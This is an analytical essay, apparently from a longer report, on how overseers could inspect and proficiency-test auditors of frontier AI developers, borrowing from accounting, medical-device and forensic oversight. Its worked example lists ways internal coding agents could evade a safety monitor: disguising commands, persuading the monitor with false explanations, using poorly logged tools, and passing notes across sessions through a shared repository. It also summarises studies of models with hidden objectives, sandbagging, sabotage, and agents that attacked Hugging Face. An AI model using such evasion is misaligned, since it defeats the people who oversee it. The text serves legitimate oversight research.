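The first part of a PCAOB inspection report is public. Part I.A lists the audits in which the audit firm lacked evidence for its opinion. Part I.B covers other breaches of PCAOB standards and rules, and Part I.C covers apparent breaches of the independence rules, including some that the firm found and reported itself. The PCAOB identifies each company only by a letter and an industry, and it omits the industry if that would reveal the company's identity. This anonymity would hardly work for frontier AI, because there are so few leading developers that most readers could use the date of the audit to guess who "Developer A" was.

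Part II contains criticisms of the firm's quality control, which is how the firm makes sure its audits are good. The inspectors may read partners' personnel files to see whether the firm rewards careful auditing or winning business, and they may look at how it decides whether to accept a risky client. They may also compare their findings on an audit with those of the firm's internal reviewers. An overseer of AI auditors could make the same comparison with little effort. If the auditor's own reviewer had approved a report that the overseer found deficient, the problem would probably extend beyond that report.

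The PCAOB keeps the criticisms in Part II private for 12 months and publishes them only if the firm has not fixed the problems to the PCAOB's satisfaction by then. In September 2026, the PCAOB (2026) released further portions of two earlier reports for this reason. Firms have a strong incentive to improve, because doing so keeps the criticisms private for good. Meanwhile, a firm's clients and their investors may not know about the weakness. A year is probably too long for AI audits, because a developer may release several models in that time and the same auditor may report on each.

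A firm can also contest a finding before publication. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog, the firm has 30 days to challenge the draft report with the PCAOB's board, and then up to 30 days to ask the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to review the final version. Both processes are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether a finding was dropped between the draft and the published report. An overseer of AI auditors could at least publish how many findings it dropped after a challenge, and why, without naming the audits.

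Penalties come through a separate process. Inspectors can refer a case to the PCAOB's enforcement division, the SEC or another authority, but a deficiency in an inspection report does not establish that the firm did anything punishable. Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* reports 33 completed enforcement actions over auditing in 2025, with $17.6 million in penalties. In one case that December, the PCAOB sanctioned a US firm for violations that included failing to supervise an unregistered firm in China. Separating inspection from punishment probably makes interviews more useful, since staff have less reason to fear that their answers will lead to prosecution.

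The law requires the PCAOB to review selected audits and evaluate the audit firm's quality control (OpenJurist, *15 USC 7214*). The PCAOB's *Draft 2026-2030 Strategic Plan Goals and Objectives* (2026) proposes moving to "a quality control-focused approach" to inspections. QC 1000, a new standard that requires firms to evaluate their own quality control every year, takes effect on 15 December 2026. The SEC approved the last amendments to it in November (Bramwell, 2026, *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*).

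Reviewing an auditor's quality control makes some sense for a firm with hundreds of clients, where good quality control is evidence about the many audits that nobody inspects. Auditors of AI developers do so few audits that an overseer could read a large share of them and would have little reason to rely on the auditor's manuals instead.

### Watching an audit, and reading the company's own file

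Accreditation bodies also send assessors to watch auditors during part of a real audit. ISO/IEC 17011, the international standard for accreditation bodies, calls this witnessing. The assessors listen to the interviews and see how the auditor chooses what to sample, but they leave the questioning to the auditor and give no advice. Afterwards they record any failure to meet the requirements, which the auditor has to correct. People who took no part in the assessment decide on the accreditation.

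A witness can notice things that an audit file doesn't record. For example, an engineer may hesitate when the auditor asks which agents the monitor covers. A good auditor would ask again, but a poor one might write down the first answer and move on, and nobody reading the notes later would know there was more to ask.

An auditor who knows the overseer is watching will probably work harder than usual, so a witnessed audit is better evidence of what the auditor can do than of what it normally does. Witnessing also takes a lot of time and brings more people into the developer's offices, so for a three-week red-teaming exercise, an overseer might attend only the meeting that sets the scope, a few interviews, and the session where the team decides which attacks succeeded. Observers normally do not intervene in the audit, but the overseer would need a rule that lets a witness raise a dangerous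 flaw the auditor has missed without waiting for the final report.

Before a manufacturer can sell a pacemaker in the EU, a notified body must assess it, as with some high-risk AI systems. The manufacturer gives the body a technical file with designs, test results and clinical evidence, much of it confidential. Article 45 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation requires the national authority to review an appropriate number of these assessments. The authority must plan its sample to represent the types and risks of the devices the body has certified, particularly high-risk devices.

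The authority checks the manufacturer's own documents as well as the notified body's work. For example, a notified body might write that a clinical study had shown a pacemaker to be safe over five years. An inspector who saw only the notified body's notes might find this claim well documented, but one who also had the study could see that it had followed most patients for only two years. The inspector judges whether the notified body could properly reach its conclusion from the documents it had, without testing the pacemaker or running a new trial.

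Under the EU method, an overseer of AI auditors would see everything the developer gave the auditor, while under the PCAOB's method it would see only what the auditor kept. The EU method is better at catching an auditor who overlooked a document, but it exposes more of the developer's secrets, and reviewers who have all the original evidence may end up repeating the assessment. As a compromise, the overseer could start from the auditor's file and have the right to request any document it mentions.

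### What an AI audit file would have to hold

Any method an overseer chooses depends heavily on the auditor's record. Under the PCAOB's documentation standard, AS 1215, an experienced auditor with no connection to the audit should be able to understand from the file what the firm did, found and concluded. For AI audits, this means an inspector should be able to trace each sentence of the auditor's conclusion to evidence. The table lists what the file would need to contain for that.

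| In the audit file | What an inspector can check |
|---|---|
| The claims that the auditor tested, in their exact words | Whether the conclusion is broader than the tests |
| The exact versions of the model and monitor, with settings, permissions and dates | Whether the auditor tested the system that its report describes |
| Every request for access, with the reason, date and answer | Whether a refusal left a gap that the report does not mention |
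| The test plan, with a date before testing began, and all later changes | Whether the auditor changed the tests or the pass mark after seeing results |
| Full transcripts and logs, including discarded runs | Whether the auditor counted and labelled the results correctly |
| The effort to draw out capabilities: prompts, tools, number of attempts, staff time | Whether a model that failed a task had a fair chance to succeed |
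| Disagreements among the audit staff, and how the lead auditor settled them | Whether the auditor ignored a well-founded doubt |
| Drafts, the developer's comments, and the reason for each resulting change | Whether the developer corrected facts or softened conclusions |

Kalkar and colleagues propose rules for several of these records. Before testing, the auditor would write down the question, the system version, its methods and the evidence it needs to reach a conclusion. It would document and justify any later change. If it needed more access, it would record the request, the reason and how going without it would affect the assessment. A developer that objected would have to propose an alternative, and if the two sides still disagreed, an impartial arbitration authority would decide.

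A fixed plan suits red-teaming less well than routine testing, because a good attack often starts with something odd that the tester notices halfway through. Kalkar and colleagues address this by having auditors report the results of planned tests separately from those of later exploration. Auditors can still improvise, but they cannot run 50 unplanned tests and present the five most favorable results as planned.

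The record of effort is particularly important when an auditor reports that a model could not do something dangerous. If a model succeeds at a task in 5% of attempts, ten attempts will all fail about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), while 100 attempts will all fail less than 1% of the time. An inspector who reads only that the model failed cannot tell whether the auditor made ten attempts or 100. Better prompts or tools might also raise the success rate, so the inspector needs to see which ones the auditor used.

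A single transcript can run to millions of tokens, so the overseer's staff would have to sample. They could draw 30 transcripts at random, read the relevant passages and check whether the auditor had labelled each transcript correctly. If the auditor used AI agents for the analysis, as METR and Redwood did at OpenAI, this would also test the agents' work.

The developer's comments need careful handling because some of them will be right. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have structured opportunities to correct factual errors without gaining undue influence over the conclusions. An inspector can often distinguish corrections from undue influence by comparing drafts. For example, METR changed a rating after Anthropic sent it further scan results, which gave it new evidence for the change. If a rating improves after a phone call and the file contains no new evidence, the auditor should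 explain why the rating changed.

Recording disagreements could backfire. Staff who know an inspector will read their doubts may stop writing them down, or record every quibble to protect themselves. An overseer could reduce the first problem by never treating a disagreement as a fault in itself. It could also ask junior staff in interviews whether they had raised concerns that are missing from the file.

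Developers and inspectors also have conflicting needs over how long the auditor should keep the file. Developers want outsiders to hold as little confidential material as possible, and Kalkar and colleagues suggest secure environments that restrict copying and retention. An inspector who arrives a year later, however, needs that material. The developer could store a locked copy on its own systems, but the overseer would then need a way to confirm that nobody had altered it.

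### A worked inspection

A hypothetical developer claims that the monitor on its internal coding agents catches most attempts to get around security restrictions, and that staff read every severe alert within a day. An auditor spends five weeks on site, endorses both claims, and reports that the monitor caught 90% of the auditor's attacks. The overseer selects this audit for inspection because a failure of the monitor could have serious consequences. Its inspectors decide to examine the handling of alerts, the coverage of the monitor, and the attacks.

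The auditor's work on alerts is good. The auditor obtained the full log of 1,500 severe alerts, drew 60 at random and traced each one to the developer's staff records. Staff had read all 60 within a day. If staff had read 5% of all the alerts late, a random sample of 60 would have had less than a 5% chance of including no late ones, so the auditor had solid evidence that staff read the great majority of alerts promptly. It did not have enough evidence to say that staff read "every" alert promptly, and the inspectors note that the auditor should change that word.

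The inspectors find a larger problem with coverage. According to the access log, the developer has 14 groups of internal coding agents. The auditor asked for the monitor's records on all of them and received records on 11. On the ninth day the developer refused to provide records on the other three, which work on unreleased research, and the auditor did not pursue the request. The auditor's report still describes the monitor as covering the developer's "internal coding agents", with no exceptions. The inspectors can see that the auditor drew a conclusion about 14 groups from evidence on 11, without needing to know what the other three do. If the report had disclosed the gap, the inspectors would have had nothing to object to, because Kalkar and colleagues treat a well-supported finding of insufficient evidence as a valid outcome.

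The attacks cause the most trouble. The auditor had planned 80, with 20 of each of four kinds, and carried them all out:

| Kind of attack | Monitor caught |
|---|---|
| Disguising a forbidden command as a harmless one | 19 of 20 |
| Writing a false explanation to persuade the monitor | 18 of 20 |
| Using a tool that the monitor records poorly | 17 of 20 |
| Spreading a forbidden action over several sessions | 6 of 20 |

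The monitor caught 60 of the 80 attacks, and the auditor's first draft reported 75%. The developer then commented that its agents keep no memory between sessions, so none of them could carry out an attack of the last kind. The auditor removed the 20 attacks of that kind, which left 54 caught out of 60, or 90%.

A member of the audit team objected in writing that the agents share a code repository, where one session could leave notes for the next. OpenAI's agents had passed messages through a repository in much the same way before they attacked Hugging Face. The file contains no reply. In an interview, the lead auditor recalls that one of the developer's engineers settled the point by phone, but nobody made a note of the call or tested what the engineer said.

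The inspectors still do not know whether the developer's agents would ever attack in this way, and they do not try to find out. They weigh the auditor's own results and a specific written objection against an unrecorded phone call from the company under audit. They then tell the auditor in writing that it lacked sufficient evidence for the 90% figure and for its conclusion about the monitor.

The auditor replies that it has since repeated the 20 attacks and that the monitor caught 18 of them. But the auditor ran the new tests four months after its report, on an updated monitor. The finding stands because the new results show little about the version that the report described, and the auditor did not have them when it wrote its conclusion.

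Kalkar and colleagues propose that the overseer end each review with one of three documented decisions: accepted, accepted with specified corrections, or materially deficient. If "every alert" had been the only problem, the overseer would have accepted the audit with a correction and set a deadline for it. Here the evidence does not support the main conclusion, so the overseer finds the audit materially deficient. Under the proposal, an auditor whose conclusion is unsupported has to reanalyse the evidence or run further tests at its own expense. If the deficiency is serious or the auditor repeats it, the overseer pauses the auditor's new assignments and reviews its designation.

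Without running another test, the auditor could have reported the 75% with the breakdown by kind of attack, named the three groups it had not seen, and written that staff read nearly all alerts within a day. The overseer would then have accepted the audit, and readers would have learned that the monitor had a serious weakness.

It takes judgement to decide how serious a gap must be to count as material, and auditors will contest the decision. One workable test is whether the missing information would have changed a reader's view of the developer's claim. The three missing groups of agents probably meet this test, and the 20 missing attacks clearly do.

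The published report is still in circulation, and people may be relying on the 90%. Accounting has a new rule for this situation. AS 2901, which also takes effect on 15 December 2026, sets out how auditors should respond to deficiencies found after they have issued a report, according to Thomson Reuters' *What to know about the new PCAOB auditing standards*. An overseer of AI auditors would need a similar rule, probably one that requires a faster response. At a minimum, the auditor should have to attach a notice to its report within days, even if the new tests take months.

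### How many audits to inspect

Inspecting every audit this closely may be too much work, so an overseer may have to sample. Suppose that AI auditors complete 20 audits in a year and 4 of them are deficient. If the overseer inspects 5 at random, it has about a 72% chance of picking at least one deficient audit, because 4,368 of the 15,504 possible samples (about 28%) include only sound audits.

If all five are sound, the overseer has learned little about the other 15. Even if 8 of the 20 audits were deficient, a random sample of five would miss all 8 about 5% of the time. The overseer could fairly say that most of the year's audits were probably sound, but not that nearly all were.

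The 72% also assumes that inspectors recognise a deficient audit whenever they open one, which is optimistic if they read only part of it. Suppose each audit has six areas and any deficiency is in only one of them. If inspectors choose two areas at random in each of the five audits, their chance of finding any deficiency falls to about 30%. They therefore have good reason to choose areas by risk, as the PCAOB generally does. In an audit of agent monitoring, inspectors should nearly always look at what the developer refused to show and what changed between drafts.

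Choosing audits by risk can help even more. If the overseer inspects five of the eight audits it considers riskiest, and three of the four deficient audits are among those eight, it has about a 98% chance of finding at least one of them. But if it has misjudged the risks and all four are among the other 12, it finds none.

Choosing audits by risk also makes the results harder to interpret. The Center for Audit Quality's *Guide to PCAOB Inspections* (2021) notes that the PCAOB's findings do not come from a representative sample of a firm's audits. If an overseer found problems in three of the five riskiest audits, a newspaper might report that 60% of AI audits were deficient, although the sample would not support that claim. Kalkar and colleagues propose combining randomly selected audits with high-consequence ones and those that have drawn credible complaints. The overseer could then use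 the random group to estimate how common deficiencies are, and report the results from the other groups separately.

These inspections are easier when there are few audits. If the FRONTIER AI Act produces a dozen or so a year, as it might, an overseer could open every file and sample only the areas within each. It could also examine a single question across all the auditors. The PCAOB has had a "target team" since 2019 that looks at selected topics across firms. An AI overseer could, for example, compare how each auditor checks the work of its own analysis agents, since a mistake common to several auditors would be hard to spot from one file.

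### What a file review cannot detect

The PCAOB warns that its inspections are not designed to find every deficiency, even in the audits it reviews. An inspector who read every page would still miss some failures.

The auditor writes the file and can leave things out of it. If the auditor in the worked example had asked for access by phone and kept no log, the inspectors would have had no record of a refusal. The overseer could partly guard against this by asking the developer for its own copy of the correspondence and comparing it with the auditor's. The inspectors would still not be auditing the developer, because they would be checking only whether the auditor's record was complete. This check would not help if the developer and the auditor both chose to leave the same conversation out of their records.

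The developer may also have deceived the auditor. Staff who know an auditor is coming may read alerts within a day for those five weeks and let them pile up afterwards. A developer could edit the logs before handing them over, or connect the auditor to a more cautious monitor than it normally runs. Inspectors would find nothing wrong with the auditor's file and could not see these tricks themselves, but they can ask what the auditor did to rule them out, for example whether it drew logs from before it announced the audit.

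An overseer can also share the auditor's mistakes. If people across the field wrongly believe that a certain kind of test is reliable, inspectors will probably approve it, especially if they used to work for auditors. Inspections that compare an audit with accepted practice are weak at finding faults in that practice.

An inspector also can't learn much from a file about how good the auditor's ideas were. Two auditors might each plan 80 attacks, run them all, record everything and report the results accurately. If only one of them thinks of spreading an action over several sessions, the other will report a higher score for the same monitor, and its records will be just as well kept. An inspector who has read both files may notice the difference. But if neither auditor thought of the attack, the inspector would have to think of it, and could learn whether it worked only by trying it on the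 developer's system. To measure how good auditors are at thinking of attacks, an overseer would have to give them a system whose flaws the overseer already knew.

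## How can an auditor's skill be measured when the right answer is unknown?

An overseer can give auditors a proficiency test, in which it prepares a case with planted flaws and counts how many each auditor finds. In a real audit, no one has a full list of the flaws, but the overseer can have a second team repeat the work. It can then measure how much the two teams agree, or use the overlap between their findings to estimate how many flaws both missed.

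### Planted flaws in models

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran an influential test of this kind in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to pursue a goal and conceal it, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong. The goal was a form of reward hacking, which means scoring well in training without doing what the developer wanted. Three of the four teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The team that failed had only API access, meaning it could only send the model questions and read the answers. A team with the model's weights and training data succeeded, according to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026).

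This is some evidence that access matters, but only one team is known to have failed without it, and that team may also have been less skilled or less lucky. All four teams received a model with a real flaw, so the game could not show whether they would have raised a false alarm about a sound model.

Goyal and colleagues studied access more systematically, using small neural networks as auditors. They varied the network's size, how much of the model it could see, and how many queries it could make. In one task, the network had to detect whether a developer had swapped the model's real response for its response to a different input, and seeing inside the model was decisive. In another, it estimated how differently a model treated two groups of people, and extra queries and computing power helped more than access did. The results from these simulated auditors are weak evidence of how much a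 human team would gain. But they suggest that an overseer should compare auditors only under the same conditions, and that a score earned with full access may not carry over to an audit through an API.

AuditBench is a much larger set of test cases, with 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 behaviours and not to admit it when asked. Some flatter every user, and others give only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. The auditor was an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, which examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It submitted ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. This scoring is generous, since a human auditor who reported nine false flaws along with one real one would not be very useful.

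The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it used only ordinary chat. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having a second AI model write many varied texts for the audited model to continue. Other tools made the agent worse. One that altered the audited model's internal activity to make it more honest lowered the success rate to 22.3%, because the altered models often confessed to faults they didn't have and the agent followed these false leads. An overseer who gave auditors credit for owning sophisticated tools could therefore reward less effective auditors.

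How the researchers planted a behaviour also made a large difference. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues say they don't know which kind of training best matches the difficulty of auditing future models. An auditor's score on a test like this depends heavily on the tester's choices, so a pass mark of, say, 50% means little by itself.

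### Sound models and false alarms

Every model in AuditBench also has a planted flaw, and an auditor who suspects everything would do well on such a test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the UK government's AI Security Institute, avoided this problem by including decoys. One team prepared five models. Two sandbagged, meaning they did worse on some tests than they could. The other three did not, but the team could give them harmless odd habits, such as switching languages, that might look suspicious. A second team then had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbagging models.

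The team classified one of the five models correctly. It missed one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three sound ones. With another 80 person-hours and permission to retrain the models, it classified two of the five correctly, the same score it would have got by flagging all of them. Taylor and colleagues warn that one team and ten models (counting a practice round) are too few to estimate a detection rate.

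Anthropic got a much better result when it tested a lighter version of its own pre-release audit. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes five models, three of which would sabotage Anthropic's work. An automated tool produced about 2,100 transcripts. A researcher who does a similar job in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to study the results, and he classified all five models correctly. Someone who tossed a coin for each model would do this one time in 32. A mediocre audit could also produce this result, because one that catches only half of such saboteurs would catch all three one time in eight.

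The tool's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The evidence against the other two was in individual transcripts, and the tool lost it when summarising thousands of them. The researcher found it by reading some of the worst-scoring transcripts. An overseer should therefore test people and tools together, as they work in a real audit. The overseer should also set the test itself, since Anthropic both set and took this one.

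Concealment probably explains much of the difference between these two results. The team that built the sandbagging models was trying to fool the auditors, while Anthropic did not train its saboteurs to hide what they did. A proficiency test should match what the auditor claims to detect. AAL-1 auditors do not claim to uncover intentional concealment, so a fair test at that level would use planted careless mistakes.

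### A mock developer

These experiments all test how well someone examines a model, but an auditor of safety processes spends much of its time on records and interviews. The closest published test of that work uses records of research projects. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) had one researcher carry out ten AI safety projects honestly and then produce 12 sabotaged versions that reached wrong conclusions. They gave the records to 25 auditors, who completed 104 audits of 90 minutes each. The auditors could see the logged file changes and commands, use AI assistants, and rerun experiments.

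The auditors did only slightly better than chance. When a random audit of a sabotaged record was compared with a random audit of an honest one, the auditor of the sabotaged record was the more suspicious 59% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. At one cut-off for suspicion, the auditors caught 51% of the sabotaged records but also flagged 31% of the honest ones. They fully identified a planted flaw in 17% of the cases where they had the chance. Of the 33 flaws, 16 were missed completely by every human auditor.

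These figures probably understate what a professional audit team could do. The saboteur was an expert who already knew the honest result of each project, the auditors varied in experience, and 90 minutes is very short. But the auditors knew that about half of the records contained sabotage, so they had more reason to look for it than an auditor at a real company would.

An equivalent test for safety processes would need a mock developer. The tester would invent a company and write six months of its records, including an incident register, monitoring logs, staff messages and release approvals. Former employees of AI companies could play its managers in interviews. The tester would then plant gaps such as these:

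| Planted gap | How a careful auditor could find it |
|---|---|
| Staff discussed an incident in messages but never entered it in the register | Compare a sample of messages with the register |
| The log shows a severe alert as read by someone who had already left the company | Check the names in the log against the staff list |
| One group of agents runs outside the monitor | Compare the list of agents' permissions with the monitor's records |
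| A manager lowered an incident's severity two days before a release | Read the register's edit history alongside the release calendar |
| The approved risk assessment covers an earlier version of the model | Compare version numbers |

The records should also contain harmless oddities, such as duplicate entries, a late review with a good documented reason, or missing logs from a known power cut. An auditor who reports these as failures would lose marks. Before the first test, an independent group should confirm that an auditor could find every gap from the material provided, and check for mistakes the tester made by accident. AuditBench has a similar problem, because its models may have unwanted behaviors from before the researchers trained them, and an agent that reports one of these is not really wrong.

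The tester could also score the written conclusion. An auditor that finds seven of ten gaps and states clearly which records it never saw may be more useful than one that finds eight and declares the whole process sound. But a mock developer has no future contracts to offer and nobody who will be angry about a bad report. The tester would therefore learn whether an auditor can find problems, but much less about whether it is willing to report them to a paying client.

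### Tests that auditors do not notice

Auditors who know they are taking a test may also work differently from usual. Forensic laboratories have dealt with this problem for years because, as Forensic Resources' *The Blind Leading the Blind* explains, they too cannot measure accuracy on real cases, where the truth is unknown. Accredited laboratories have to take proficiency tests, but *Blind testing in firearms* reports that most of these come from an outside vendor, that analysts know they are tests, and that the packaging and paperwork do not look like those of a normal case. Several scholars have also criticised the tests as too easy.

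In 2015, the Houston Forensic Science Center began slipping mock cases into its analysts' routine work. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes the programme's growth to six sections of the laboratory, from toxicology to digital evidence, in addition to the tests that accreditation requires. The laboratory's quality staff create the samples and know the expected answers. By 2018 they had submitted 973 samples, and analysts had recognised 51 of them as tests.

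Recognising a test may change how examiners answer, but the evidence is suggestive at best. Undark's *Rifling Through the Evidence* (2026) reports that 3 of 11 examiners in the firearms tests spotted mock samples, one of them because a gun smelled too old. A 2025 analysis of the laboratory's data found that examiners who recognised a test were 43.5% more likely to answer "inconclusive". Other researchers dispute this, the journal has opened an investigation into the paper, and the head of the laboratory points out that very few examiners took part.

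Many studies of firearms examiners count "inconclusive" as a correct answer, so an examiner can avoid errors by declining to decide. Maria Cuellar, a statistician quoted by Undark, compares this to giving a student full marks for not answering. Tests of AI auditors could have the same problem. In a real AI audit, "insufficient evidence" can be the right conclusion, as Kalkar and colleagues say. But when a proficiency test includes a flaw and the tester has made sure there is enough evidence to find it, an auditor who answers "insufficient evidence" has missed the flaw. The tester should report such answers separately instead of counting them as correct.

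A blind test of a whole AI audit is hardly possible, because there are so few frontier developers that every auditor would notice an invented one. Smaller tests inside a real audit could work. When METR and Redwood investigated the attack on Hugging Face, they gave AI agents most of the work of analysing 1,196 transcripts. A quality manager could add 40 transcripts with known contents to a set like that and check how the team labels them. This would test only the analysis, but it would need no help from the developer.

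With the developer's help, the overseer could also plant a false incident in the copy of the register that the auditor receives. The developer might warn the auditor, or claim afterwards that a real gap was one of the planted ones. The overseer can disprove that claim if it keeps its own dated list of everything it planted. It should never plant flaws in live safeguards, since an agent or an attacker could exploit them.

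Making fake material convincing is difficult in AI too. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, measured how easily test conversations with a coding model could be told apart from real use. The test-writing tool's "realism win rate" rose from 4.6% to 32.8% when they gave it real instructions, tool definitions and code from deployed systems. The paper is about tests of models, but an auditor's analysis agents might recognise planted transcripts in the same way. An overseer would probably do better to adapt old records from real developers than to invent everything.

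### Repeating an audit

Re-performance, in which a second team with the same access repeats all or part of an audit, needs no planted flaws. If the second team finds an unreported serious flaw that was present during the first audit, the overseer knows that the first team missed it. If the second team finds nothing new, the overseer learns much less, because both teams may have missed the same flaw. In the study by Shenoy and colleagues, single audits completely missed a planted flaw in 74% of cases. A second auditor with a 17% chance of fully identifying a flaw that the first one missed would fail to do so 83% of the time.

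Repeating an audit uncovers more. In that study, single audits scored 21.9% on average, on a scale that gives half credit for a partly identified flaw. Combining two audits of the same record raised the score to 33.9%, and combining all the available audits, between three and six per record, raised it to 47.0%. Even these combined scores assume that someone can pick out the correct diagnoses from reports that also contain wrong ones.

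The comparison between two teams is fair only if they examined the same version of the system. The developer would therefore have to keep copies of the model, the monitor and the logs until the overseer had decided whether to order a repeat. Interviews cannot be repeated under the same conditions, because an engineer who is asked the same question a second time has had time to prepare.

Repeating a whole audit would roughly double its cost. The overseer could instead choose a random part to repeat, such as 20 of the auditor's 80 attacks, much as back-checks in pollution audits repeat only some of the original measurements. Another approved auditor would do the work, so the overseer wouldn't have to evaluate the developer. Brundage and colleagues want audit procedures to be automated and reproducible wherever feasible, which would make partial repeats much cheaper.

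Work done by AI agents is particularly easy to repeat. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* points out that people cannot play the same auditing game twice, because they know the answer after the first time, while an agent can start afresh any number of times. Anthropic's agent found the hidden goal from the experiment by Marks and colleagues in 13% of its attempts, and the rate rose to 42% when the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings. A single run that finds nothing is therefore very weak evidence that nothing is there, and the auditor's file should state the number of runs. But more runs mostly reduce the role of luck, and they help much less with a flaw the agent cannot recognise.

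### When two auditors agree

Once two teams have examined the same controls (the individual safeguards and procedures in a safety process), the overseer can measure how consistent they are. Suppose that each team passes 40 of 50 controls, and that they reach the same verdict on 40 of the 50:

| | Team B passes | Team B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team A passes | 35 | 5 | 40 |
| Team A fails | 5 | 5 | 10 |
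| Total | 40 | 10 | 50 |

The teams agree 80% of the time, which sounds good. But two teams that each passed 80% of the controls at random would agree on 68% of them: they would both pass a control 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and both fail it 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, removes this effect. It divides the agreement above chance by the most that was possible:

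(0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean no more agreement than expected by chance. The score is so low because the teams mostly disagree about where the problems are. Of the 15 controls in the table that at least one team marked as failing, only 5 were marked as failing by both.

The gap between the two measures grows as failures become rarer. If each team fails only two of the 50 controls, with no overlap, the teams agree 92% of the time but kappa is about −0.04. A developer could truthfully advertise 92% agreement even though the teams did not agree on a single failure. Kappa is also imprecise with so few controls. An approximate 95% interval for the kappa of 0.375 runs from 0.03 to 0.72, or from almost no agreement beyond chance to fairly good agreement.

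Even a high kappa shows only that the teams are consistent with each other. Two teams that learned the same method from the same people may make the same mistakes. Two teams that pass every control agree completely, though kappa can't be calculated for them because the formula divides by zero. Low agreement is more informative, because if each of the ten disputed controls has one right verdict, the two teams made at least ten errors between them.

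Before blaming auditors who disagree, the overseer should check whether the controls have one right verdict. If a control requires staff to review severe alerts "promptly", one audit team may allow a day and the other a week. In that case, both teams have done their work properly, and the overseer needs a clearer standard.

### Estimating what both teams missed

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them, and counting the marked fish in the next catch. An overseer can apply the same method, called capture-recapture, to two audits. Suppose the first team finds 12 flaws and the second finds 10, with 6 in common. The second team found half of the flaws the first team found. If it also found half of all the flaws, there are 20 in total (12 × 10 / 6). Together the teams found 16 different flaws, so about 4 remain undiscovered.

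The calculation assumes that the teams worked independently and that every flaw was equally easy to find. In practice, both teams will notice the obvious flaws and miss the obscure ones, especially if they use similar methods. This increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. If the developer also had 10 flaws that neither team's methods could detect, the teams would have reported the same 12 and 10 flaws, and the estimate would still be 20, but the true total would be 30, with 14 unfound.

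This estimate could have failed badly on one record in the sabotage study, which contained six planted flaws. Four of the record's five auditors fully identified the same flaw, and none fully identified any other. If an overseer had compared two of those four auditors and counted only full identifications, both would have found the same single flaw. The estimated total would have been 1 × 1 / 1 = 1 flaw, with none left to find, when five remained.

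Teams with different methods should give a better estimate. In the same study, GPT-5.6 Sol fully identified two flaws that no human auditor had found even in part, and people fully identified one that none of the AI models had. But no person or model fully identified 13 of the 33 flaws, so using different methods solved only part of the problem. The estimate can also be far too high if two teams divide the work between them, because their findings will overlap little.

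The estimate also depends on someone deciding when two findings describe the same flaw. One team may write that the monitor misses certain agents, and the other that a research tool keeps incomplete logs. If a reviewer decides that one of the six shared flaws is really two separate ones, the estimate rises from 20 to 24 and the number still unfound from 4 to 7. Chance adds uncertainty too. With the original figures, a common approximation gives a 95% interval of 16 to about 25 flaws, so zero to about nine could remain unfound. When the teams have similar training and tools, an overseer should treat the estimate as a rough minimum.

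### How much a test score can show

Proficiency tests also give imprecise results because they contain few planted flaws. An auditor who finds 8 of 10 scores 80% on that test. If the auditor has the same, independent chance of finding each flaw, the 95% interval for its underlying detection rate runs from roughly 44% to 97%, so it may find nearly all such flaws or miss more than half. Finding 80 of 100 would narrow the interval to about 71% to 87%, but a mock developer with 100 realistic gaps would be expensive to build and would hardly resemble a real company.

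A pass mark therefore produces many wrong decisions. If an overseer requires auditors to find at least 8 of 10 flaws, an auditor who finds 80% of flaws in the long run would fail about 32% of the time, and one who finds 60% would pass about 17% of the time. False alarms are just as hard to measure. An auditor who wrongly accuses 45% of sound developers would still clear five sound cases in a row about 5% of the time. The overseer could add up results over several years and publish the interval with the score. It could also use a single test mainly to exclude very weak auditors, since finding only 1 of 10 fairly obvious gaps shows a serious problem.

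Auditors will prepare for whatever the overseer tests. Anthropic acknowledges a mild form of this problem, because it developed its agents on the same hidden-goal game that it used to test them, which may have inflated the results. Sheshadri and colleagues released the AuditBench models with descriptions of all 14 behaviours. This helps research, but the published set would make a poor licensing exam because auditors could study the answers. An overseer would need fresh, secret cases, and even then auditors would talk to each other. If the first few tests all hid a gap in the incident register, later candidates would search the register and neglect the rest.

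Planted flaws may also differ from natural ones in ways that nobody can fully check. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that their models are easier to audit than models whose bad behaviour developed gradually, because narrow training leaves clear traces. A mock developer might likewise be too easy to audit, since a gap quickly added to tidy records may stand out. The overseer could compare auditors' test scores with what inspections later find in their real work. If high scorers produced as many deficient audits as the others, the test would probably be measuring the wrong thing.

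Scores go out of date as well. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding about an AI system should apply only to the version that the auditor examined, and the same reasoning applies to auditors whose work depends on AI. In the sabotage study, Claude Fable 5.1 fully identified 31.8% of the flaws, compared with 17.4% for the average human audit, although the sample was too small to rule out that the two are equally good. Among the study's nine AI auditors, the generally more capable models tended to identify more flaws. An auditor that switches to a new analysis model may therefore become better or worse without changing its staff, so the overseer could require a short retest after the switch.

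Better tools also make an old test easier. An auditor whose score rises from 60% to 80% over two years may still be no better at finding flaws in the developers' newest systems, which have changed too. The overseer could include a few secret cases from earlier years in each new test. If auditors improved on the old cases but not on the new ones, their skills would be growing only about as fast as the difficulty of the work.

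## Has checking the auditors improved audits in other fields?

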